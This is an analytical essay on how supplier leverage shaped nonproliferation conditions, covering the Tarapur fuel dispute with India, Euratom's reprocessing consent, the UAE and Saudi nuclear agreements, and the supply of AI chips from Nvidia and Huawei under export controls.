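Before the Act passed, the American ambassador had asked India to give up nuclear explosions and consider full-scope safeguards, according to a State Department record. In another State Department conversation, India's ambassador warned that refusing to license the next fuel shipment could cause blackouts in Gujarat and would help the opponents of Prime Minister Morarji Desai. American officials found Desai easier to deal with than his predecessor, Indira Gandhi.

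The independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve each fuel shipment. Carter overruled it in April 1978, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. When Desai visited Washington that year, Carter promised to make every effort the law allowed to keep Tarapur supplied, but their governments never agreed on safeguards. The historian Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, considers Carter's diplomacy with India that summer a public relations victory with little substance.

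In March 1979 the NRC approved a shipment itself. Commissioner John Ahearne voted for it because he thought Desai's government had turned away from nuclear weapons. But Desai soon left office. In August the NRC asked the State Department what the change of government meant for a pending fuel application, and in October it asked about a second. It did not receive the answers until 7 May 1980, two months after the deadline. By then Gandhi was prime minister again and had not ruled out another "peaceful" nuclear explosion.

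The two applications covered 39.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to at most 2.7%, about half as much as the station's initial supply. The State Department argued that the full-scope requirement did not apply, because the exporter had filed both applications in time and had reasonably expected to ship before the deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) rejected this reading. The commissioners concluded that Congress had intended the deadline as a "guillotine", and on 16 May they voted 4–0 that they could not issue the licences.

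In a separate opinion, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky explained that refusing the two shipments would put little pressure on India. India already had enough fuel to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983, and the shipments would keep it running until about 1985. India also held about 200 tons of spent American fuel, from which it could separate more than a ton of plutonium. Assuming 10 kg per weapon, as Canadian officials had in 1958, that would be enough for about 100 weapons. India had made clear that if supply stopped, it would consider itself released from the 1963 agreement and free to reprocess the fuel.

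Gilinsky described this spent fuel as a hostage. Its buildup complicates the idea that a supplier has more leverage at the tenth reload than at the first sale. Each reload kept India dependent on the next one but also gave it more plutonium that Washington wanted to keep under inspection, so by 1980 the United States also had something to lose from a cut-off.

Carter authorised the exports in June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that the shipments would keep existing safeguards in place and deny India a reason to claim that the United States had broken the agreement. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Gilinsky had warned that if India did not have to meet the requirement, other countries would ask for exemptions. Carter answered such objections by insisting that the applications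 had met the deadline and set no precedent.

The House of Representatives voted 298–98 against the two shipments in September, but the Senate voted 48–46 to allow them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. India received only one. In October its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said India needed the second immediately because earlier delays had forced Tarapur to run below capacity. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Muskie (1980) passed on the message and asked officials to work out when India would really need the fuel.

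### French fuel on the 1963 terms

The next two years produced what Rao, speaking to the upper house of India's parliament in October 1982, called a stalemate (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). India maintained that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. The Americans replied that Congress would not let them supply the fuel. India then told them it would have to end the agreement unless they found a way to save it.

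In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the enriched uranium, with the 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards otherwise unchanged. India accepted after checking with both governments. India's two disputes with Washington had been over reprocessing and over whether safeguards would continue after 1993. France raised no objection to Indian reprocessing, but it then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao refused and said French participation was out of the question without the original terms. An Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive's *Indo-French Ties* indicates that France later dropped the issues it had raised.

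The United States thus gave up the sale and its demand for full-scope safeguards to preserve inspection of Tarapur. In this case a second supplier, France, helped keep safeguards in place. France could supply the fuel because it had no law like the American one, and the suppliers' guidelines did not yet require full-scope safeguards.

India had few other sources of fuel. Rao denied that the Soviet Union was going to supply it, and Piloo Mody, an opposition member, doubted that anyone would sell to India on the 1963 terms. Another member reported that the plant was running at 40–50% of capacity. India still did not open its other facilities to inspection, which suggests that it objected very strongly to full-scope inspection. The prospect of continued supply did give India a reason to keep the 1963 agreement, which Rao said had advantages that India hoped to retain until 1993.

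France stopped supplying Tarapur when the 1963 agreement ended, a year after nuclear suppliers had made full-scope safeguards a condition of new exports. Some Indian officials saw the cutoff as a ploy to make India join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India did not join, but agreed to keep the material already supplied under inspection.

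| Safeguards agreement | What it covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, under the 1963 agreement | The Tarapur reactors, American fuel and plutonium made from it | Until the 1963 agreement ended |
| 1989 | Nuclear material from France and anything made with it | No fixed end |
| 1994 | All nuclear material covered by the 1971 agreement and by two exchanges of letters in 1993 | No fixed end; suspended in 2017 |
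| 2009 | Civilian facilities chosen by India | In force since May 2009 |

The IAEA's *Agreement of 11 October 1989 Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990) shows that by 1989 India had accepted safeguards without an expiry date on French material, which it had refused to do in 1982. The agreement does not mention Tarapur by name.

The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) banned the use of the material in any nuclear explosive device, whereas the American agreement of 1963 banned only its use in weapons and for other military purposes. But the 1994 agreement covered the reactors only while they contained safeguarded material. This was close to India's position in 1963 that the equipment was subject to inspection because of the fuel.

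India never accepted full-scope safeguards. Because of this refusal, the suppliers' 1992 rule isolated it from international nuclear trade, and a uranium shortage later kept its reactors running below capacity. In 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India and ask Congress to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

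The suppliers then changed their rules to let India trade. In return, India accepted the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), which brought more civilian plants under inspection but left out its military facilities. World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal* reports that Russia was among the first to sell under the new rules, with uranium for Tarapur. So more than three decades after its first nuclear test, India got much of what the 1978 Act had tried to withhold, while keeping a weapons programme closed to inspectors.

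### Euratom and the right to approve reprocessing

Full-scope safeguards caused Euratom little trouble because its members without nuclear weapons had been under them since 1977. Reprocessing was the difficulty, as Euratom's agreements with the United States did not require US approval for it.

France and Britain were expanding their reprocessing businesses, and several European governments planned to use plutonium as fuel. SIPRI records that some critics suspected a commercial motive behind American opposition. The United States was behind Western Europe in fast breeder reactors and had enough uranium to do without plutonium. A right to approve each batch of spent fuel would also have let Washington interrupt operations at expensive European plants.

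The United States did not cut Euratom off at the deadline, and its officials looked for ways to show that trade could continue. The State Department's *Memorandum for James R. Shea* (1979), for example, recommended licensing the export of 68.5 tonnes of natural uranium to France. Eurodif would enrich the uranium there, and General Electric would make it into fuel in California for a planned Swiss reactor. Congress had promised a year and a half earlier to increase American enrichment, but General Electric was relying on a French plant.

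The old Euratom agreements banned the use of American material in "atomic weapons" but did not mention peaceful explosions, which the Act also prohibited. The State Department argued that any nuclear explosive counted as an atomic weapon, and therefore concluded that France and Britain met the "equivalent" of the American requirement. The department could read the agreements flexibly enough to satisfy the Act on explosives and inspection, but the agreements still gave the United States no right to approve reprocessing.

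The Act let presidents waive this requirement while negotiations continued. In March 1995, President Clinton was still notifying Congress that cooperation would continue without the right (*Message to the Congress on Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM*, 1995). He had sent a very similar message a year earlier, and the threat to stop supply had become a yearly formality.

The agreements themselves would expire on 31 December 1995, which put more pressure on both sides. Talks in Washington broke down in March 1995. Wilkie (1995), in *Nuclear trade at risk after EU-US talks break down*, reported that more than $2 billion in sales was at stake. Without a new agreement, Siemens would be unable to import fuel from its own American factory, and the British utility Nuclear Electric would be unable to import uranium from its mine in Wyoming. British Nuclear Fuels was building a £300 million plant to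 make plutonium fuel, mainly for Japan. Japan needed American permission to use the plant because the United States had supplied the original uranium, and it would not get that permission without a new agreement.

By then Europeans could buy enriched uranium from several sources, so the remaining American leverage came largely from European companies' investments in the United States and from American conditions on uranium, which still applied after it passed through other countries or was reprocessed. But a halt would hurt American exporters and, Wilkie reported, could disrupt plans to dilute weapon-grade uranium from the former Soviet Union. It might also have given Iran an argument at the conference that was about to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

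In July 1995 the European Union's governments sent their negotiators back to Washington, and the two sides signed an agreement on 7 November. Euratom accepted that reprocessing needed American approval. The United States gave that approval in advance and for the long term, so it would not have to approve each batch. According to the text sent to Congress, it could suspend its consent if reprocessing no longer met American legal criteria, including those for safeguards and physical protection. Japan, Norway, Finland and Sweden already had agreements with similar provisions.

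GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) found that the text met the law's requirements for American consent. The GAO was still reviewing the proposed agreement in March 1996, more than two months after the old agreements had expired, so trade under an agreement seems to have stopped for a time.

Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) takes a much harsher view, arguing that successive administrations dismantled the legal limits on reprocessing over almost 20 years and left Washington with little control over spent fuel in Euratom and Japan. The GAO was judging whether the consent right existed, while the Brookings paper was judging how much control it gave. Washington would probably use a right to suspend all reprocessing only after a serious breach, whereas case-by-case approval would have let it object to a particular shipment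 without threatening the whole relationship.

### Whether using leverage destroys it

One objection to the Act was that using supply as leverage would soon reduce that leverage. Neff and Jacoby wrote in 1979 that doubts about fuel supply gave countries a reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, or to hurry towards plutonium breeders. New conditions meant to prevent proliferation could make these doubts worse, as had just happened when Canada withheld uranium that Japan and others had already contracted to buy.

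Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing its fuel would cost a country 100, and that a share in a new enrichment plant would cost 8 more than buying from the United States. If the country puts the chance of a cut-off at 5%, its expected loss is 5, which is too low to justify the plant. If it sees the United States cut off another customer and raises its estimate to 10%, the expected loss is 10 and the plant becomes worthwhile. Once the plant exists, its owners will keep using it even if the United States becomes a more reliable supplier. The country's outside option B has therefore permanently improved, which weakens the American ability to impose any condition, including ones unrelated to the original dispute.

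A threat could avoid this if it applied only to countries that reject inspection, because everyone else would then have no reason to revise the 5%. The Act's promise of reliable supply was meant to make this distinction. But Euratom's members had accepted full-scope safeguards and still faced a new demand over reprocessing, and India's contract had 15 years left when Congress changed the conditions. Even a government that met every American requirement in 1978 might reasonably have wondered whether Congress would add more.

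In a 1981 essay reprinted in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Scheinman (2004) argued that a supplier's own controls were becoming less practical and less effective. He thought refusing to sell sensitive technology could gain time but could not work in the long run. He preferred joint ownership of enrichment and reprocessing plants, so that no single government could decide what to do with them.

Many governments reached a related conclusion at the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical conference that Carter had proposed in 1977. From 1978 to 1980, eight working groups with members from 46 countries and five international organisations studied how to reduce proliferation risk at each stage of making and using nuclear fuel. Argentina, Brazil, France and India took part although they had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

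The group on enrichment wanted few plants, with new ones built only to meet commercial demand, and a competitive enrichment market open to developing countries. Buyers who could choose among suppliers would have less need to build plants of their own. This weakens the case for a monopoly, because a sole supplier may be able to demand more inspection but also gives its customers a stronger reason to become independent.

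The conclusion came from a conference of buyers and sellers, many of whom had a direct interest in a competitive market, and the working group did not test it against data. SIPRI also points out that the conclusion covers only commercial motives. A country that wants enriched uranium for weapons may build a small plant even if many companies are willing to sell it reactor fuel.

Later experience broadly fits both the finding and SIPRI's reservation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* reported in 2014 that world enrichment capacity comfortably exceeded demand and that most countries still bought their enrichment abroad. It listed only 11 countries with commercial enrichment plants, including Argentina, which was restarting its plant. Iran was also on the list, although it could have bought fuel more cheaply.

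The two disputes give less support to the objection that using leverage destroys it. The Act did not create the main competitors, since Urenco, Eurodif and Soviet exports all came first. India had built most of its programme without American help before 1978, so the Tarapur dispute does not explain its independence. The American share of world enrichment capacity had fallen to 7% by 2014, but partly because the United States had retired its three old plants. The 1974 suspension of new orders is better evidence for the objection, because it sent customers to other suppliers, which were already seeking business.

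Defenders of the Act can reply that its main effect was on other governments, which saw what happened to India and decided not to follow its example. This is possible, but such decisions leave little evidence. South Korea and Taiwan are not examples, because they had backed down over reprocessing plants before the Act passed. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary studied American pressure on South Korea, Pakistan and Iran, and over the West German sale to Brazil. He found mixed results, and concluded that Washington often put other interests first and that underlying conditions in the buyer's country usually mattered more than American diplomacy.

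The Act more plausibly influenced other suppliers, who adopted its full-scope requirement in 1992. The Arms Control Association's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act* says this can be viewed as a major success of the Act, although the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme was a more immediate reason for the suppliers' decision. It also says the Act's wider goals were no closer to being met 30 years after it passed.

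## Agreements without a fuel monopoly: the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and Saudi Arabia in 2026

In May 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia signed an agreement with the United States that contains no such promise and could lead to an enrichment plant. Both countries could have bought fuel from Russia or Western Europe instead, so the UAE's promise shows that buyers sometimes accept strict conditions even when they have other suppliers.

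### The enrichment market today

Russia is now the largest enricher. In the early 2020s its state company, Rosatom, could perform about 27 million SWU a year, a little over 40% of world capacity. Urenco had just under 30%, and state-owned companies in China and France had most of the rest.

The United States imports most of the enrichment it uses. Its one large commercial plant, in New Mexico, belongs to Urenco and can meet roughly a third of American demand. Congress banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024, when American utilities were buying about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia, but the law lets them seek exemptions until 2028. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the Saudi agreement, expects supply to tighten when those imports stop, although the government has given several companies grants to start or expand production.

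A Gulf state would need very little of the world's enrichment capacity. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. At 116,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts, they would need about 325,000 SWU a year, roughly half a percent of world capacity.

### Why the Emirates gave up enrichment

Experts call a binding promise to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing the "gold standard". American law does not require it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts 26 American agreements, and only those with the UAE and Taiwan include this promise. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA look for nuclear activities that a government has not declared.

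The UAE's promise covers the whole country, whoever supplies the uranium or the equipment. In the 1950s, American inspectors could track only what the United States had supplied and the plutonium made from it. Washington therefore obtained a wider commitment from the UAE than it had usually sought during its fuel monopoly.

In April 2008, before signing the agreement, the UAE government published a nuclear policy that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* says the country volunteered for the strictest safeguards. That may somewhat overstate how voluntary the decision was, because the UAE signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with the United States in the same month and knew what Washington wanted.

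The promise not to enrich uranium cost the UAE little money. It planned four reactors with a combined output of 5,600 megawatts, which would need about 650,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant of that size would have had to compete with much larger ones in Russia and Europe. The UAE wanted electricity, and nuclear power now provides a quarter of what it uses.

The UAE also benefited from promising not to enrich uranium. Some members of Congress distrusted the country because smugglers had moved nuclear equipment through Dubai, and Iran's enrichment programme had made other governments wary of any new one in the region. The promise helped set the UAE apart from Iran. For a government that wants to reassure others, *c*, the cost of accepting a condition, can be close to zero or even negative.

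The United States still had some leverage. In December 2009 the UAE ordered its reactors from the South Korean company KEPCO, whose design descended from an American one and used American components, so the sale depended partly on American approval. The UAE also relied on the United States for its defence. But it could have ordered Russian or French reactors, and when it bought fuel in 2012 it contracted for enrichment with Urenco, France's Areva and Russia's Tenex. The agreement did not lead the UAE to buy enrichment from an American company.

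Under their agreement, the Emirates may seek a revision if the United States gives another country in the region more permissive terms, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### What Saudi Arabia signed

Saudi Arabia has wanted to make nuclear fuel as well as run reactors. In 2019 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In 2023 he said it would make fuel from its own uranium, although a 2022 international survey had judged the country's known deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

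In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave critics another reason to worry by saying that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Saudi Arabia is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has had a full-scope safeguards agreement since 2009, although until 2024 it used a simplified version meant for countries with almost no nuclear material. There is no evidence that it has broken the treaty.

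On 22 July 2026, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, and Prince Abdulaziz finished signing a 30-year cooperation agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement, which takes the place of the Additional Protocol. Although the safeguards agreement is called bilateral, the IAEA would carry out the inspections, not the United States. The agency's Board of Governors must approve the safeguards agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins.

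The additional inspections would apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the agreement for cooperation, and any related research, must take place at such a site. Saudi Arabia would give the IAEA a list of the sites, describe each building and its contents, report relevant imports and exports, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It would have 180 days to provide this information and would then update it every year.

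Inspectors could enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. They could also take environmental samples at particular locations to look for traces of uranium, which can reveal undeclared work. These tools and notice periods come from the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors use them in many more places.

| What inspectors may need to check | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
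|---|---|---|
| Buildings at a joint US–Saudi site | Short-notice access | Short-notice access |
| Saudi centrifuge research elsewhere that uses no uranium | Information and access | No access |
| Uranium mines and mills | Information and access | No access |
| A suspected undeclared site | Access to resolve questions | Consultation between the two governments and the IAEA |
| Traces of nuclear work across a wide area | Sampling allowed | Not included |

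The difference matters most for secret enrichment. A government that can build centrifuges elsewhere does not need to divert anything from an inspected reactor. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol in 1997 because inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme while checking the material Iraq had declared. The administration's assessment describes the Saudi safeguards agreement as giving "added confidence" against diversion, which is a more limited aim than detecting secret enrichment.

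The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* adds that the IAEA's board told the agency to include every element of the model text in each Additional Protocol. The United States was among the strongest opponents of letting countries accept only the parts they liked.

### The route to enrichment

Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", but only after a joint study. The two-year study would begin when the agreement took effect. It would consider whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia could be commercially viable, which technology to use, and whether the IAEA could inspect it properly. The two governments would then discuss transferring equipment or technology.

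Enrichment could at first go no higher than 5%. A second study could allow up to 20%, which some advanced reactors need. Most of the separative work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons is done before uranium reaches either limit. By the formula for separative work, with 0.2% tails, about 81% of it is done at 5% and about 93% at 20%. A plant that performed 325,000 SWU a year, enough to fuel the two planned reactors, could make about 1.4 tonnes of 90% uranium a year if its owner rearranged it. On Krass's figures, that is enough for 80 to 100 weapons.

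Press reports describe a possible "black box", an enrichment plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The idea resembles the State Department's 1955 plan to offer help with a European enrichment plant in exchange for lasting controls. American operators could keep the technology secret for as long as they ran the plant, but Saudi Arabia might seize the plant in a dispute. People could also learn a good deal about the technology from the joint study or from the information given to inspectors and regulators.

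The Wall Street Journal has also reported that if the study does not support an American plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The Arms Control Association suspects that such terms are in two confidential letters accompanying the agreement. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia has agreed only to delay enrichment, whereas the Emirates renounced it.

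### The argument over the agreement

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Wright promised "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" and a partnership worth many billions of dollars. The administration expects American companies to win work that might otherwise go to Russia or China. A related argument is that the United States will have more influence over the Saudi programme if it takes part, and that another supplier would ask less of Saudi Arabia.

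Russia and China may not be eager to sell enrichment technology, however. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed in 2011 to export it only to countries with an Additional Protocol or, temporarily, a suitable regional arrangement. Neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia, although both cooperate with the kingdom. Rosatom also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life and would lose that business if the customer made its own fuel. But the group's guidelines are not binding, so they do not guarantee that either country would refuse a sale.

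The commercial gains are uncertain too. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company that both governments accept. In an issue brief of 30 November 2026, the Arms Control Association's Daryl Kimball and colleagues cite reporting that one of the confidential letters lets the kingdom choose non-American companies if they offer better terms. Kimball and colleagues expect American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. Supporters of the US agreement with India, completed in 2008, also promised commercial gains, but no American company has sold a reactor to India since then.

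Critics worry most about what other governments will do. Iran is less likely to accept the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment if Saudi Arabia doesn't have to accept either. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, expects other exporters to make lenient deals with their own friends, according to CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times on concerns over nuclear*. The five suppliers who met in London in 1959 feared the same kind of undercutting, but this time the United States would be making the exception, after pushing for the 2011 rule itself.

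The Additional Protocol is a fairly normal demand. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* reports that 55 of the 65 countries that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons have accepted it. The United States made earlier agreements with Argentina, Brazil and India without requiring it, but none of these is a close precedent for Saudi Arabia. Argentina and Brazil already inspected each other, and India had nuclear weapons and was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

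### The review in Congress

Congress tried in 2019 to make such an agreement difficult. Its defence law for 2020 requires the president to send Congress a report justifying the decision before cooperating with a new partner that has no Additional Protocol, and then to wait 90 days. The Trump administration sent its report in November 2025.

The administration submitted the agreement itself on 24 August 2026. Because the president claimed no exemption from the legal requirements, the agreement can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it during 90 days of "continuous session". Kerr and Nikitin explain that weekends count toward the 90 days but some long adjournments do not. The administration expects the period to end in time for the agreement to take effect on 14 December, 112 calendar days after the submission.

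If the count had still been running when this Congress adjourned for good, it would have restarted in the next Congress. That could have been a problem for the president, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

House Democrats had introduced a resolution of disapproval by 17 September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey followed on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Markey said the deal was "about megatons and not megawatts" and pointed out that Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil, gas, wind and sun (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

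WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up the resolution. A simple majority would be enough, and some Republicans had doubts about the agreement. But the Republican-led House might not consider the resolution, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

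The two governments must also exchange notes before the agreement takes effect. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not require this, and the kingdom has long said it would join only if Israel accepted a clear path to a Palestinian state. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect but says the next Congress could obstruct it through legislation, oversight and budgets.

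### Why the terms differ

Access to other suppliers cannot explain much of the difference, because both countries had it. The Emirates could buy Russian or European enrichment in 2009, and Saudi Arabia can buy it now. China has since become a stronger competitor in reactors, which somewhat improves Saudi Arabia's alternatives to an American deal. Saudi Arabia has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies but no American one. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules would let any of those companies sell Saudi Arabia a reactor even if it did not adopt the Additional Protocol, and French and Russian companies could have sold the Emirates one on the same terms.

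American protection does not explain why the two cases differed either. Both governments depended on American weapons and military support, but only the UAE gave up enrichment. South Korea and Taiwan had backed down over reprocessing under American pressure in the 1970s. Saudi Arabia faced a milder threat, because American officials withheld nuclear cooperation but did not make the kingdom's defence depend on giving up enrichment.

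The buyers' aims explain more of the difference. The UAE had decided that it did not want enrichment, so it gave up little by accepting the American condition. Saudi leaders wanted an enrichment industry and publicly kept open the possibility of a bomb if Iran built one. Accepting the gold standard would have meant giving up a lot, and accepting the Additional Protocol might have too. The value of *c* therefore differed greatly between the two countries, even though the American demand was the same.

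An agreement became possible in 2026 because US policy changed, not Saudi aims. The kingdom had refused both conditions for more than a decade, and talks had stalled because successive administrations would not drop them. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote a bill with Markey to require the Additional Protocol and a renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing in any Saudi agreement. As secretary of state, he recommended an agreement with neither. The administration chose to give more weight to exports and its relationship with Riyadh, though the market had not changed enough in those years to force such a reversal.

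Washington had also varied its demands before. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States let Vietnam's agreement take effect in 2014 without the gold standard but kept demanding that standard from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, because it was more worried about proliferation in the Middle East. Vietnam could buy from much the same suppliers as the other two countries, so the terms of an agreement depend on what Washington chooses to demand as well as on what it could obtain.

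### What American approval is still worth

People who want easier terms often argue that the United States is no longer an important enough exporter to insist on strict ones. Russia and China now dominate the supply of reactors, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, and the United States struggles to enrich enough uranium for itself. A buyer that dislikes American conditions can order a complete power station, fuel included, from another country. On this view, if the United States demands the gold standard, it loses both the contract and any influence over the programme.

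The decline is real, but Saudi behaviour does not fit this argument very well. The kingdom spent more than ten years seeking an American agreement that it did not need for reactors or fuel. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* reports that it made American nuclear cooperation one of its conditions for normal relations with Israel. An agreement does not oblige anyone to sell anything, so Riyadh evidently valued closer ties with Washington, access to American technology and American acceptance of its enrichment plans, a combination that Rosatom could not offer.

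The long wait is weaker evidence than it appears, because Saudi Arabia has abundant oil and gas and could postpone nuclear power without running short of electricity. American approval gave the United States leverage, but Saudi Arabia had leverage too, because Washington wanted things from it, including possible recognition of Israel and large orders for American companies. The kingdom could also expect a later president to offer better terms.

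Political approval also provides less lasting leverage than enriched uranium. A fuel supplier can threaten to stop the next delivery, but once the United States has approved a Saudi enrichment plant and helped to build it, Saudi Arabia would still have the plant if the approval were withdrawn. The United States would therefore have had the most leverage before it signed, when it could still refuse what Saudi Arabia most wanted.

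Saudi Arabia's easier terms could give the Emirates grounds to reopen their 2009 agreement. The Emirates' response may show how much their promise not to enrich uranium depended on the fuel market and how much on their aims. If they keep the ban anyway, that will support the view that they never much wanted to enrich. If they ask for the same terms, the ban will look more like a concession they made on condition that their neighbours made it too.

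## AI chips: verification conditions while alternative supply grows

In late 2026, most buyers of advanced AI chips outside China depend on American companies and their partners, much as buyers of enriched uranium once depended on the United States. Some Gulf buyers have already accepted security conditions, and Congress is considering a law that would require location checks on exported chips. China, the main rival supplier, makes a growing share of the chips it uses but has few to spare for export.

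### Who makes the chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia in the United States designs the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC uses lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, machines and memory.

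Somala and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's full report measures output in H100 equivalents, a unit based on the performance of an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
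|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Even these figures overstate what Chinese industry can produce on its own, because Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used TSMC processors and South Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China made that year would raise that share to only about 11%. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

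The gap is also visible in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They put the operating chips at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

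Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Yet *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips, which would have more than three times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings. Z.ai had switched on only part of the site, so the two accounts could both be right if much of it was still idle.

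DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). By Epoch's figures, these chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now and take half of Huawei's 2026 production of the 950DT. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run them.

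### Supplying China and supplying others

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claimed this autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia cannot sell its best chips there, so this is weak evidence of how Huawei would do in open competition. Huawei also cannot meet Chinese demand. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, adds that domestic chips still cannot fully replace Nvidia's H200, and Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%.

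In September Huawei shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A few foreign sales are still possible. Bloomberg reported that month that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a government project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Malaysia had not announced a decision when *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) was published. Huawei has also competed for a government data centre in Egypt, and in June its regional cloud chief said it was considering deploying the chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

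These projects are small enough for Huawei to supply if Beijing wants it to. At $20,000 a chip, Malaysia's whole budget would buy about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's output this year. A country that wanted its own Colossus 2 would need more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in a year could provide. China can therefore offer governments with modest plans an alternative well before it can offer one to countries building some of the world's largest data centres.

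### The conditions on offer

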